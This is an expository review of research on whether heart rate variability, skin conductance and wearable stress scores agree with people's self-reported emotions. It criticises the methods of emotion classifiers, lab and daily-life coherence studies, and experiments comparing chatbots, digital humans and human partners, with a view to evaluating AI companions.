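A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort recordings into categories, such as pleasant and unpleasant. It can combine many measurements, so it might find a pattern that separates emotion from other causes even though no single measurement does.

Vincent, Jarwar and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning*. They started with electrocardiograms of people who had watched film clips and rated each one for valence and arousal, and cut the recordings into 45-second windows. For each window they calculated nine features, including RMSSD and the average time between heartbeats. They labelled every window as pleasant or unpleasant according to the viewer's rating of the whole clip. They then trained a classifier to predict the labels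 from the features and tested it on windows that were not in its training data.

Each clip has only one rating, so if a clip begins sadly and ends happily, some of its windows will have the wrong label. Vincent and colleagues left out clips rated exactly at the midpoint of the scale. This makes the categories clearer, but an evaluator of AI companions cannot leave out the neutral parts of a conversation.

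Some researchers don't choose features themselves but give the raw signal to a neural network, which learns useful patterns from it. Singh and colleagues compared both approaches on skin conductance and pulse recordings from 19 datasets. Models that used features chosen by researchers gave the best result in 107 of 114 comparisons, probably because most of the datasets are small.

### Testing on the same people or on new people

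A classifier usually scores much higher when researchers test it on people whose data it was trained on. On DREAMER, a dataset with 23 participants, Vincent and colleagues obtained 65.1 percent accuracy for valence when they trained and tested the classifier on the same people. When they held out one person at a time and trained on everyone else, the same type of classifier reached only 52.5 percent. Earlier researchers had reported up to 95.2 percent on DREAMER with same-person tests.

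One reason for the gap is that neighbouring windows resemble each other. A three-minute clip gives four 45-second windows, all with the same label. If three are in the training data and the fourth is in the test data, the classifier can succeed by recognising the clip or the time of recording, without detecting any feeling.

Testing a classifier on the same person it was trained on can still be useful, because people's bodies respond differently and an evaluation that follows users for weeks could train a classifier for each of them. The fair test would then be on a conversation from a later day, because that is when the evaluator would use the classifier.

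Even a test on new people may require some knowledge of them. Singh and colleagues scaled each participant's features between their own lowest and highest values. To do the same, an evaluator would need a recording long enough to show the user's usual range, which is unlikely to exist at the start of a first chat.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A classifier's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 58 percent of the examples are pleasant, a program that always answers "pleasant" is right 58 percent of the time. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports 53.4 percent accuracy for arousal from physiological data alone, which would be close to chance for two equally common categories but well above chance for three.

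*From Stress to Affect* (Hagos, Aryal and Burge, 2026) tested classifiers on EmoWear, a dataset of people who watched film clips while wearing a wristband and a chest sensor. Vincent and colleagues also used EmoWear, along with two other datasets, DREAMER and AMIGOS. The table compares their results for people the classifiers had not trained on. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, which for Hagos and colleagues is an estimate based on their other figures.

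| Study and dataset | Signals and method | Arousal | Valence | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues, DREAMER | Heartbeat intervals, six classifiers | – | 49.9–53.2% | 50.7% |
| Vincent and colleagues, AMIGOS | Heartbeat intervals, two classifiers | – | 50.1–56.8% | About 50% |
| Vincent and colleagues, EmoWear | Heartbeat intervals, two classifiers | – | 50.9–55.5% | 58.1% |
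| Hagos and colleagues, EmoWear | All sensors, logistic regression | 56.4% | 53.0% | About 55% for arousal, 51% for valence |
| Hagos and colleagues, EmoWear | Wristband, neural network | 83.5% | 82.0% | As above |
| Hagos and colleagues, EmoWear | All sensors, neural network | 91.8% | 90.0% | As above |

The heartbeat results are close to chance. Vincent and colleagues think the limit is physiological, since six classifiers gave almost the same accuracy on DREAMER. They also report 75 percent accuracy in a live test, but that test consisted of one of the researchers watching four clips, three of which were classified correctly. Tossing a coin for each clip would get at least three right 31 percent of the time.

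Hagos and colleagues' neural network did far better on EmoWear, and the gap is hard to explain. Their data also included skin conductance, skin temperature, breathing and movement, which probably helped. But logistic regression, a simpler method, reached only 53.0 percent for valence using summary statistics of the same signals. A random forest, which can combine those statistics in more complicated ways, reached 80.0 percent.

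It is also unclear what the network detected. Each window lasted 2.5 seconds, long enough for only a few heartbeats and often too short for a complete skin conductance response. Hagos and colleagues reduced every signal to four samples a second, too few to time heartbeats precisely, so the network could not have relied on heart rate variability in the usual sense. They acknowledge that movement may have contributed.

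If participants watched the same clips, the network may also have learned to recognise particular clips. Suppose one clip has lively music, and most viewers tap a hand to it and rate it as pleasant. A network trained on 47 people could detect the tapping in the 48th and give the correct label, yet fail on a clip that nobody in the training data had watched. The test would reveal this problem only if it held out a clip as well as a person. An evaluator needs a classifier that passes this harder test, because every conversation with a companion is new.

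The accuracies may also be less precise than they look. Hagos and colleagues report both 91.1 and 98.2 percent for what appears to be the same test of one network on wristband data from another dataset, WESAD. Both figures had standard deviations under half a percentage point, so the accuracy seems to depend on details of the set-up that the standard deviations do not reflect.

Singh and colleagues provide another check, because EmoWear is one of their 19 datasets. Their best F1 scores on it with only skin conductance and pulse were 0.67 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. F1 combines precision (the share of "pleasant" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of pleasant examples that the classifier finds), so it is not directly comparable with accuracy, and its chance level is not necessarily 0.5. If 58 percent of the examples are pleasant, a classifier that always answers "pleasant"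 has a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score for the pleasant category is 2 × 0.58 × 1 ÷ (0.58 + 1) ≈ 0.73. A score of 0.78 may therefore be only a small improvement over that classifier.

Across the 19 datasets, the best F1 scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 for arousal and from 0.40 to 0.98 for valence. Each is the highest score from many combinations of models and signals, so it probably overestimates performance somewhat. Because scores vary so much between datasets, a high score on one is weak evidence of how well a classifier would work on chats.

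Bayes' theorem shows what these accuracies would mean for one user. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a moment in a chat was unpleasant. On DREAMER, the best classifier of Vincent and colleagues labeled 64.6 percent of unpleasant windows as unpleasant, but also 58.6 percent of pleasant ones. An "unpleasant" label from this classifier would raise the probability from 30 to about 32 percent. The same label from the best network of Hagos and colleagues would raise it to about 79 percent. That would be useful evidence if the network worked as well on chats as on film clips, but neither study tested conversations with an AI companion.

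### WESAD and DEAP

Many older accuracy figures, now mainly of historical interest, come from the WESAD and DEAP datasets. WESAD, released in 2018, contains recordings of 15 people at rest, watching comedy clips and taking a stress test involving a speech and mental arithmetic. The best classifier in the original paper identified the three conditions with about 80 percent accuracy in people it had not been trained on. Hagos and colleagues have raised this to 99.0 percent.

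Even a score of 99 percent does not mean the software can recognise stress in a chat, because the labels mark the part of the experiment. The stress test differs from rest in speech and mental effort as well as in feeling. Hagos and colleagues say posture or activity may have helped, and they interpret the result as recognition of the experimental conditions.

DEAP, a dataset released in 2012, pairs people's ratings of their feelings with recordings of their brain and body activity. Almohammed and colleagues list 2022 results of about 84 to 86 percent accuracy for methods tested on DEAP and another dataset. At least one of these methods used brain recordings, so these figures are a poor guide to what a wristband can detect.

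### Where the labels come from

A classifier can only learn to reproduce the labels in its training data. In the datasets Singh and colleagues compared, the labels came from self-report, the task researchers had assigned, or trained observers.

Labels based on the task are accurate only if everyone reacted as the researchers intended. Someone who enjoys public speaking is still labeled as stressed during a speech. In one of the 19 datasets, people lifted a chair, jumped, walked and ran, and the labels depended on the activity. The best F1 score for arousal was 0.88, but a classifier could have reached it by detecting exercise. Another dataset used a memory test, and the best score was 0.83, which may reflect mental effort. An evaluator wants to separate emotion from physical activity and mental effort, but these classifiers could confuse them in a chat.

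Singh and colleagues also trained classifiers on datasets with one kind of label and tested them on datasets with another. Classifiers trained on task labels reached an F1 score of at most 0.63 on self-reported feelings, compared with 0.87 on labels from trained observers. This suggests that it is easier to recognise what people were doing than how they said they felt, although the datasets also differed in their devices and activities, which may explain part of the gap.

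Self-reported labels are closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but they make the classifier less independent of users' ratings. If people in the training data politely rated dull clips as pleasant, the classifier would learn to label the bodily signs of boredom as pleasant. It could then agree with users' ratings because both contain the same error. Using trained observers does not fully solve the problem, since their labels may also draw on self-reports. Singh and colleagues describe their observers' labels as based on both behaviour and self-reports.

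A classifier trained on other people's ratings is still partly independent of one particular user's rating, because random errors in the training ratings partly cancel out and the classifier is not given this user's rating. If it worked well on chats, it could flag a user who gave five stars while showing signals that other people had mostly produced during unpleasant conversations. The evaluator would then have a reason to ask the user more about the chat, but the user's body might also just react differently from those of the people in the training data.

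## How closely do the signals agree with what people report?

An evaluator checking a user's rating against a bodily signal needs to know how closely a person's reported feelings and bodily signals usually rise and fall together, which psychologists call coherence. If coherence were nearly perfect, a mismatch would be a good reason to doubt either the rating or the sensor, but if it is weak, mismatches are normal and mean little.

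### Agreement within a person and between people

A researcher can ask whether a person's signal rises when that person's rating rises, or whether people who give higher ratings have higher signals. The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. Suppose two users rate how activated they feel from 1 to 10 at three moments in a chat, while electrodes record their skin conductance.

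| Moment | User A's rating | User A's conductance | User B's rating | User B's conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 8 µS | 5 | 2 µS |
| Second | 3 | 9 µS | 6 | 3 µS |
| Third | 4 | 10 µS | 7 | 4 µS |

Within each user the correlation is 1, but user B gives higher ratings than user A and has lower conductance. An evaluator who pooled all six pairs would get a correlation of −0.72 and might conclude that conductance falls as people become more activated. But user B may just have drier skin or choose higher numbers for the same feeling.

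*Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024), a review of two decades of research, recommends measuring coherence within each person. Studies that compared people with one another have mostly found little or no relation between feelings and bodily signals. Such comparisons also require people to judge how strong their feelings are relative to other people's, which is hard.

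### Laboratory experiments

In most of the experiments the review considers best, people watch films and turn a dial to show how they feel from second to second. Researchers correlate the dial readings with the signal. Because sweating and heart rate can lag behind a feeling, they repeat the calculation with one recording shifted by up to ten seconds in either direction, in one-second steps. This gives 21 correlations per person, and researchers usually keep the strongest.

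In an experiment that Iris Mauss and others published in 2005, 59 female students watched a film with an amusing scene, a sad scene and another amusing scene. Skin conductance level rose with amusement, with an average correlation of 0.51, but fell as sadness rose (−0.39), so a strong unpleasant feeling does not always raise it. A combined measure of heart rate and the pulse at the finger and ear correlated at 0.22 with amusement and 0.00 with sadness.

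These results make more sense if skin conductance follows arousal, since people usually feel less aroused when sad than when amused. Rattel and colleagues (2020) asked 44 Austrian students to rate their arousal and valence after each of 15 film clips. The size or frequency of skin conductance responses correlated at 0.57 with arousal but only 0.22 with valence. Heart rate did not track either rating well.

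Two other experiments in the review were more like a chat. Zerwas and colleagues (2023) recorded 160 women as they watched a film and as they gave a stressful speech. They told the women that a friend and a panel of judges would later watch the speech. Butler and colleagues (2014) recorded 186 female students as they discussed an upsetting film with a stranger. The table gives the average within-person correlations reported by Mauss and colleagues. Where the researchers used the time between heartbeats, the table reverses the sign so that a positive number means a faster heart.

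| Experiment | What people rated | Heart rate | Skin conductance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauss and others, film | Amusement | 0.22 (combined measure) | 0.51 |
| Mauss and others, film | Sadness | 0.00 (combined measure) | −0.39 |
| Rattel and colleagues, films | Arousal | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Rattel and colleagues, films | Valence | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Zerwas and colleagues, film | Valence | 0.06 | 0.41 |
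| Zerwas and colleagues, speech | Valence | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Butler and colleagues, conversation | Strength of feeling, pleasant or unpleasant | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The conversation is the most relevant to AI companions, and its figures were among the lowest, even though Butler and colleagues kept whichever time shift best fitted the expected direction. Some of the women were told to hide their feelings or to think about the film differently, and hiding feelings weakened the agreement between feelings and heartbeat. But many people also manage their feelings in ordinary conversation. Talking itself changes both signals, which probably lowered the figures for both the conversation and the speech. This is only one study of conversation, and its participants talked to a person rather than a machine.

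### How the choice of method can inflate coherence

Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Coherence between subjective experience and physiology in emotion*, reported stronger agreement. They had 63 adults turn a rating dial during four films and combined heartbeat, skin conductance, blood pressure and pulse measurements into a single signal. The correlation between this signal and the dial ratings averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.60 across individuals. Agreement was highest during the most intense film and lower in people who said they tended to suppress the expression of their feelings.

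Each person's score in that range was the strongest correlation with its sign removed, so nobody could have scored below zero. A person whose signal fell when their feelings grew stronger could get the same score as someone whose signal rose. The range therefore doesn't show that the signal rises with feeling to some degree in everyone. The ratings also counted both very pleasant and very unpleasant moments as intense, so the result concerns how strong a feeling was, not whether it was pleasant.

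Saito and colleagues (2023) calculated coherence with and without the signs of the correlations for 56 Japanese adults who watched five films. During a film chosen to provoke anger, the average correlation between rated arousal and skin conductance level was −0.07 with the signs kept and 0.62 with them removed. During a film of abstract shapes, intended to be neutral, the figures were 0.14 and 0.60. Removing the signs made coherence seem about as high for the neutral film as for the anger film.

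The shapes may not have been neutral, since viewers rated them about as unpleasant as a scene of a boy whose father has just died. But chance is also a likely explanation. Two lines that drift slowly over a few minutes often correlate strongly, positively or negatively, even if they are unrelated. Keeping the strongest of 21 correlations raises the figure further. As a stricter test, Mauss and colleagues suggest pairing one person's ratings with another person's signal. Coherence within a person should be clearly higher than in these random pairs.

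The same caution applies to the review's overall figure, an average correlation of 0.28 between feelings and bodily signals in the American experiments. The studies ranged from 0.09 to 0.43. Feelings agreed better with behaviour, mostly facial expressions, at 0.49. A correlation of 0.28 means one measure accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in the other (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The review averaged the correlations without their signs, so the fall in skin conductance during sadness counted as agreement. This is reasonable for deciding whether feelings and the body are connected, but an evaluator has to know which way the signal should move.

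Mauss and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because measurement errors weaken correlations and feelings in a laboratory are milder than many in real life. Both points are fair, but the evidence that stronger feelings produce more coherence is mixed. The 2005 experiment found some support for it, as did Brown and colleagues, but three other studies found no effect.

A University of Oxford study recorded heart rate, skin conductance responses and pupil size in 51 people during a task that provoked emotions, and looked for patterns shared by these signals and people's ratings. Two patterns described the data well. One included both the ratings and the bodily signals, which is evidence that the two agree to some extent. The other consisted almost entirely of bodily signals changing together without any matching change in the ratings. So when two sensors agree, they may be detecting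 something that the person does not experience as a feeling.

### Stress tests

Emotional and physiological responses to stress tests at times overlap little, according to *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025), which cites a 2012 review by Campbell and Ehlert of whether the two correspond. Stress tests ought to be a favourable case for agreement, because giving a speech or doing mental arithmetic in front of judges reliably affects both feelings and the body.

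A stress test can raise a group's average heart rate and average stress rating even if the people who report the largest increases in stress aren't the ones whose heart rates rise most. This would happen if half the participants reported much more stress and had slightly faster heart rates, while the other half reported slightly more stress and had much faster heart rates. An evaluator who knows only that stress tests raise both averages therefore can't assume that one measure can substitute for the other.

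### Daily life

Most research on coherence comes from laboratories. Hachenberger, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Heart Rate Variability’s Association with Positive and Negative Affect in Daily Life* that few studies have repeatedly measured HRV and feelings in the same people in everyday settings. They recorded participants' daytime electrocardiograms for seven days and asked them to report how they felt in the moment.

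*Capturing emotion coherence in daily life* (Van Doren et al., 2021) reports the most encouraging result, that heart rate and EDA were higher on average when people rated themselves as more awake or active. The study followed 25 American adults for four weeks, recording both signals and prompting participants for these ratings six times a day. The strength of the relation varied substantially from person to person.

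The wording of the question may have increased the agreement. Someone walking to work is likely to feel active and have a fast pulse, whatever their emotions. The result supports using these signals as a rough guide to felt arousal, but it does not show that they would detect whether a conversation had emotionally affected someone who was sitting still.

Siepe and colleagues ran a much larger study, with far less encouraging results. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin VivoSmart 4 watch for 85 days and answered four prompts a day. One item was "I feel stressed right now", rated from 1 to 7. Every three minutes the watch produced a stress score from 0 to 100, based on heart rate, heart rate variability and activity. The score does not include EDA, so the study did not test how well EDA agrees with reported stress.

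The stress analysis included 730 students. The researchers averaged each student's watch scores over the half hour around each prompt and compared that average with how far the student's stress rating was from their usual rating. When students rated their stress one point higher than usual, the watch score was on average only 0.49 points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in reported stress went with an increase of 0.026 standard deviations in the watch score.

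The watch score varied far more with the time of day than with students' stress ratings. Compared with the morning, it was about 19 points higher at midday and about 23 points higher in the evening. At the average slope of 0.49 points per step, the six steps from the lowest possible stress rating to the highest correspond to an increase of only about 3 points. Without the time of day, the average relation between ratings and scores accounted for about 0.1 percent of the variance in the scores.

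This result did not depend on a single choice of method. Siepe and colleagues averaged the watch scores over 15 different time windows, which lasted from 15 minutes to four hours and fell before, around or after the prompt. The slope ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Using the highest scores in each window instead of the average improved the agreement only slightly. Students who reported more stress on average than other students had slightly higher watch scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

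### How much people differ

An average slope close to zero could mean that the watch score is almost unrelated to reported stress in everyone, or that the two rise together in some people and move in opposite directions in others. Siepe and colleagues used a model that estimates how much the true slopes vary between students, separately from the random error in each student's data. The estimated standard deviation of the slopes was 1.29, much larger than the average slope of 0.49.

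The model assumes that slopes follow a normal distribution, so it implies a proportion of people whose slope is negative. Zero lies 0.49 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 0.38 standard deviations below the average, and about 35 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point:

P(slope < 0) = Φ(−0.49 ÷ 1.29) = Φ(−0.38) ≈ 0.35

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. So for roughly one student in three, the watch score tended to be lower when the student reported more stress. This estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and many of these negative slopes would be very small.

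Stress would be hard to infer from the score even for a student whose score rises unusually steeply with reported stress. A slope two standard deviations above the average is 0.49 + 2 × 1.29 = 3.07. At that slope, going from the lowest to the highest stress rating would raise the student's score by about 18 points, slightly less than the ordinary difference between morning and midday.

Laboratory stress tests show a similar spread. Petrova and colleagues (2021) compared heart rate with negative feelings in 279 adults before a stress test, after it, and after a writing exercise. Mauss and colleagues report an average slope of 1.26 with a standard deviation of 1.89. Under the same assumption, about 25 percent of people would have a slope below zero. Each person gave only three ratings, so some of that spread is probably error.

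An evaluator could try to learn how the signal relates to each user's reported feelings before relying on it. For the watch score, this would take weeks of ratings from each user, and for many users the score would have no useful relation to how stressed they feel. Siepe and colleagues found that age, gender and symptoms of depression did not predict how strong this relation was for a given student, so there is no obvious way to avoid collecting the ratings.

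### Three explanations of disagreement

When a signal and a rating disagree, the sensor may be poor, the rating may be poor, or the two may be measuring different things. An evaluator looking for dishonest or mistaken ratings can easily overlook the other two explanations.

Sensors make errors, and in the watch study the data processing may have added more. About 57 percent of stress scores fell between 0 and 25, the range that Garmin labels as rest, and the scores seemed to be cut off at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin did this to avoid telling customers too often that they were stressed. Such a cutoff would make the score less useful for research. But the laboratory experiments used much better equipment and still found modest agreement.

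A simple formula shows how much error would be necessary to explain such low correlations. Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a measurement without random error, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the signal)

If feelings and the signal agreed perfectly and were measured equally reliably, an observed correlation of 0.28 would mean that each measure had a reliability of only 0.28, with random error making up 72 percent of its variation. If each had a more plausible reliability of 0.7, the true correlation would be 0.28 ÷ 0.7 = 0.4. Random error probably hides some agreement, but it is unlikely to hide near-perfect agreement.

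Poor reports may also contribute. Siepe and colleagues measured stress with a single question, and the average rating was only 2.43 out of 7, which left little room for it to fall. But careless answers cannot fully explain the weak agreement, because the same students' ratings of how well they had slept agreed much better with the watch. A rating one point higher went with about 20 more minutes of recorded sleep, and the standardised relation was 0.26, ten times as strong as for stress. Reported tiredness was in between, with a standardised relation of −0.082 to the watch's "body battery", a score meant to show how much energy a person has left.

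Some evidence suggests that coherence depends on how well people notice or admit their feelings. Sze and colleagues (2010) found the highest coherence in experienced meditators, followed by dancers and then by people with neither kind of training. In a study of 1,065 adults by Sommerfeldt and colleagues (2019), those who tended to cope by denying problems showed less coherence between reported stress and heart rate, possibly because they reported less stress than they felt.

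The result for meditators has another possible explanation. People trained to notice their bodies may feel their heart beating faster and raise their rating because of it. Their ratings would then agree better with the signal without being more accurate about emotion. The agreement would also be weaker evidence for an evaluator, because the rating would depend partly on the same heartbeat the sensor recorded.

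The last possibility is that both measurements are accurate but concern different things. Siepe and colleagues describe a study by Guan and colleagues (2022) in which people wore the same model of watch after a vaccination. Heart rate and stress scores stayed high for some time, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch probably detected their bodies' response to the vaccine, and the people may also have been right that they felt fine.

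Siepe and colleagues cite earlier studies of daily life in which sensor measures of stress were related to positive as well as negative feelings. An exciting evening with friends could therefore produce a high stress score from the sensor even though the person accurately reports little stress.

Different unpleasant feelings can also affect heart rate in opposite ways. Hastings and colleagues (2009) showed films to 215 American adolescents. During sad films, heart rate was higher with greater anxiety and lower with greater feelings of depression. If a questionnaire combined the two into one score for negative feeling, these effects could cancel out, and heart rate would appear unrelated to the score.

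Theories of emotion differ over how closely reported feelings and bodily signals should agree. In some, including Ekman's and Levenson's, an emotion coordinates feelings, behaviour and the body, so the three should mostly change together. In others, including Russell's, they can occur separately and come together only when the situation requires it. Mauss and colleagues repeat the psychologist James Coan's example of meeting a bear. In the wild, a person feels afraid and the body prepares to run. At the zoo, the same person may still feel afraid, but running is unnecessary, so the body may hardly respond. Reading a hurtful message from an AI companion is more like the zoo, since the user can be very upset without needing to do anything physical.

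### Why a mismatch does not show that the user is wrong

Suppose a user reports feeling calmer than usual during a chat, but their skin conductance is higher than usual. To judge what this means, an evaluator needs to know how often such mismatches occur when people report honestly. If ratings and signals both follow a normal distribution and correlate at *r*, the chance that they fall on opposite sides of the person's own average is

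P(mismatch) = ½ − arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. The table applies this to three of the results above.

| Result | Correlation | Chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance responses and rated arousal, Rattel and colleagues | 0.57 | 31% |
| Average of the American experiments, Mauss and colleagues | 0.28 | 41% |
| Watch score and reported stress, Siepe and colleagues | 0.026 | 49% |

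Two unrelated measures would disagree half the time, so the watch score is barely better than chance. Even the strongest of these relations would produce a mismatch in almost a third of cases.

If 10 of 100 users misreported their arousal, each claiming to be calmer than usual when they were more activated, or the reverse, a signal with a correlation of 0.28 would not match about 37 of the 90 honest reports and 6 of the 10 false ones. A mismatch would therefore raise the probability that a report was false from 10 percent to only 14 percent (6 of 43). With a correlation of 0.57, it would rise to 20 percent.

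These numbers are approximate, partly because the self-reports used to calculate the correlations contained errors. That problem is hard to avoid because researchers judge the signals against self-reports. To show that a report is wrong, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as messages in which the user describes being upset, or a different answer to a later, more private question.

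## What have physiological studies of chatbots, digital humans and robots found?

Group averages might show that one companion activates people more than another, even if individual users' bodily signals agree poorly with their own ratings. Researchers have used heart rate and skin conductance in this way to compare chatbots with people, expressive digital humans (talking animated characters on a screen) with plainer ones, and robots with laptops.

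### Talking to a person or to a chatbot

*Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting* (Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which randomly assigned 297 people to talk with a person, to talk with a chatbot based on a large language model, or to a control condition. Talking with a person reduced loneliness and increased feelings of connection more than talking with the chatbot did, but HRV fell in both kinds of conversation. Proctor and colleagues interpret the fall as a short-term strain on the body, and suggest that conversation with people requires some "social activation energy" but brings a larger psychological reward.

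HRV fell in both conversations, so an evaluator who took lower HRV as a sign of a bad experience would have marked both down, including the one that helped more. The evaluator also could not have used the fall to tell which conversation helped more, unless HRV fell by different amounts. Proctor and colleagues do not report the amounts in the abstract of their conference poster.

Speech is the strongest alternative explanation for the falls in HRV. The abstract does not specify whether participants spoke or typed, what the control group did, or whether anyone measured breathing. If participants spoke in both conversations while the control group sat in silence, HRV could have fallen because talking changed their breathing. If they spoke to the person but typed to the chatbot, speech could explain only the fall during the conversation with the person, and the mental effort of writing might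 explain the fall with the chatbot. Having the control group talk aloud about a neutral topic, and recording everyone's breathing with a belt, would help to separate these effects from the strain of social interaction.

Lower HRV has also accompanied worse moods. In *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, university students did a creative task with or without an AI code generator. Halfway through, HRV, measured by RMSSD, was lower in the AI group. By the end, that group's positive mood had fallen by an average of 3.7 points on the PANAS questionnaire, and its negative mood had risen by 3.1. Writing code is very different from confiding in a companion, but the contrast with Proctor and colleagues' result is a reason not to assign lower HRV a fixed emotional meaning.

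*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) studied 12 people who give emotional support to others as they typed messages to a system based on a language model. Heart rate variability, measured as RMSSD, was higher during the chat than before it in 7 of them, and heart rate was lower in 9, with an average change of −1.91 beats per minute. If rises and falls were equally likely, RMSSD would rise in at least 7 of 12 people about 39 percent of the time. The fall in heart rate is less likely to be due to chance, but participants may have settled down after arriving. The bodily changes did not consistently match how participants said they felt.

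### A teacher and a chatbot in Singapore

Another experiment shows how much the result can depend on how researchers summarise a signal. In *Moods, Bots, and Bodies*, 30 university students brainstormed for 25 minutes with either a human teacher or a generative AI chatbot. They wore EmbracePlus wristbands, which recorded heart rate, EDA and skin temperature, and completed mood questionnaires before and after the session. Mood improved in both groups, but positive mood improved more with the teacher. Students who used the chatbot also reported increased stress and discouragement.

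The course of the bodily signals over the session did not differ between the groups. However, the chatbot group had higher "cumulative cardiovascular activation", which the researchers calculated as the area under the curve. This measure adds up a signal over the whole session. For heart rate in beats per minute, it is simply the number of heartbeats:

- A student whose heart rate stays at 80 for 25 minutes has 80 × 25 = 2,000 heartbeats.
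- A student whose heart rate climbs steadily from 60 to 80 averages 70, which gives 70 × 25 = 1,750 heartbeats.

The first student has the higher total, although only the second student's heart rate rose. Subtracting each student's resting heart rate would correct for this, but the abstract doesn't mention a resting baseline. The chatbot group may therefore have had higher heart rates before the session began. If resting heart rates have a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, the averages of two random groups of 15 will differ by more than 3.7 beats per minute about a third of the time. Over 25 minutes, that adds up to more than 90 heartbeats.

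The researchers also compared the signals with moods. A higher total for pulse went with negative moods, and a higher total for skin temperature with positive ones. These results could easily be due to chance, because the study allowed many comparisons. For example, comparing three signals with ten moods would give 30 comparisons. Even if no real relations existed, one or two would probably reach statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

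Nanyang Technological University's *What our body’s response reveals about AI in the classroom* (2025), an article by three researchers about what appears to be the same project, suggests another explanation for the cardiovascular result. The chatbot used Socratic questioning, and its conversations had less small talk and more discussion of the topic than the teacher's. Students who used it may have been thinking harder, which can raise heart rate without distress. Several students preferred the chatbot because they felt less judged, so some had good experiences that the group averages don't show.

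The preprint concludes that chatbots can "sustain comparable physiological engagement". With only 30 students, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups responded alike. The word "engagement" also makes bodily activation sound more positive than it may be. In the university's article, one of the researchers recalls feeling their heart rate climb during a useless exchange with a phone company's chatbot.

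In *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, participants reported more stress when they consulted a human physician than when they consulted what they believed was an AI. Salivary cortisol, a stress hormone, fell over time in every group, and it fell more in the AI groups. People who found the consultation more credible also reported more stress, so some may have stayed calm with the AI because they did not take it seriously. The result of comparing a companion with a human partner will therefore probably depend on who the human partner is and what the conversation is about.

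### Expressive and plain digital humans

Comparing two versions of the same system avoids some of these problems, because participants can have the same conversation with both. Loveys, Sagar and colleagues (2021) compared two versions of Holly, a digital human with the face and voice of a young woman, in *Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human*. When participants met her in 2019, Holly followed a script and could not compose new replies as current chatbots do.

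The researchers recruited 198 adults in Auckland and analysed data from 195. Each participant spent 15 minutes alone with Holly, exchanging answers to 28 increasingly personal questions, including one about the last time they had felt lonely. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions, which combined an emotional face, a neutral face or a black screen with an emotional or neutral voice. An Empatica E4 wristband recorded heart rate, EDA and skin temperature. Processing errors destroyed 25 of the wristband files, leaving data from 170 people.

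The table compares the two voices.

| Measure | Emotional voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| How caring Holly seemed (5 to 50) | 29.45 | 27.42 |
| How supported participants felt (0 to 100) | 59.23 | 65.77 |
| Average EDA during the conversation | 3.07 µS | 1.71 µS |

All three differences were statistically significant, but heart rate and skin temperature did not differ. Participants thought Holly was more caring when her voice was emotional, yet they felt less supported. An evaluator who had only the EDA could have attributed the higher values to warmth or to disappointment, and each explanation is consistent with one of the ratings. Loveys and colleagues suggest that people felt less supported because Holly's emotions followed her own words rather than what the participants said.

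The difference in EDA may have had little to do with the voice. Loveys and colleagues averaged each person's EDA over the conversation without subtracting a resting level, although participants had put on the wristband before completing the first questionnaire. The standard deviation with the emotional voice was 5.38 µS, larger than the average, which suggests that a few people had very high values. If each voice group had 85 people, and five people in one group had a conductance of 25 µS instead of 2 µS, that group's average would rise by 5 × 23 ÷ 85 ≈ 1.35 µS, almost exactly the difference between the voices. Random assignment makes such an imbalance less likely but does not rule it out.

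The researchers also tested seven effects (of face, voice, gender and their combinations) on each of three bodily measures. About one of these 21 tests would be expected to be significant by chance, and two were. These were the effect of voice and an effect of gender, with men having higher EDA than women. The abstract attributes the higher EDA to men who heard the emotional voice, but the analysis found no significant interaction between voice and gender.

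The signals also did not reflect a large difference in reported stress. Men who heard Holly's voice from a black screen rated their stress at 17.55 out of 100 on average, compared with 34.36 for men who saw her neutral face. The face had no significant effect on heart rate, skin temperature or EDA, either alone or in combination with gender. An evaluator who relied on the wristband would have concluded that the face made no difference. The ratings and the signals could both be accurate, because the signals were recorded during the conversation and participants rated their stress afterwards.

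### A digital human that responded to bodily signals

Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, tested a digital human that responded to users' physiological signals. The 23 participants talked with two versions of the same character about emotional pictures and related experiences. The neutral version gave neutral replies and showed no expression while the participant talked. The empathetic version estimated the participant's valence and arousal every five seconds from brain activity, EDA and an optical pulse signal. It then mirrored the estimated emotion in its face and chose a suitable reply from a set the researchers had written in advance.

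Participants rated the empathetic version as more empathetic and liked it more. Their HRV was also higher with it, and a Shimmer3 sensor on their non-dominant hand recorded larger EDA peaks. Saffaryazdi and colleagues took the higher HRV as a sign of better emotion regulation and the larger EDA peaks as a sign of arousal and engagement.

These interpretations make it hard for the empathetic version to fail. If HRV had fallen, Saffaryazdi and colleagues could have taken that as excitement, and if EDA had fallen, as calm. Some participants said they had felt nervous with the empathetic version, and one called it "realistic but weird". The researchers accept that such feelings may have contributed to the larger EDA peaks.

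Thirteen of the 14 heartbeat measures differed significantly between the two versions, but many of these measures are closely related, so they are not 13 independent pieces of HRV evidence. Speech could explain the difference, because the empathetic version talked about its own feelings and gave different replies, which may have changed how much of the time participants spoke and how they breathed.

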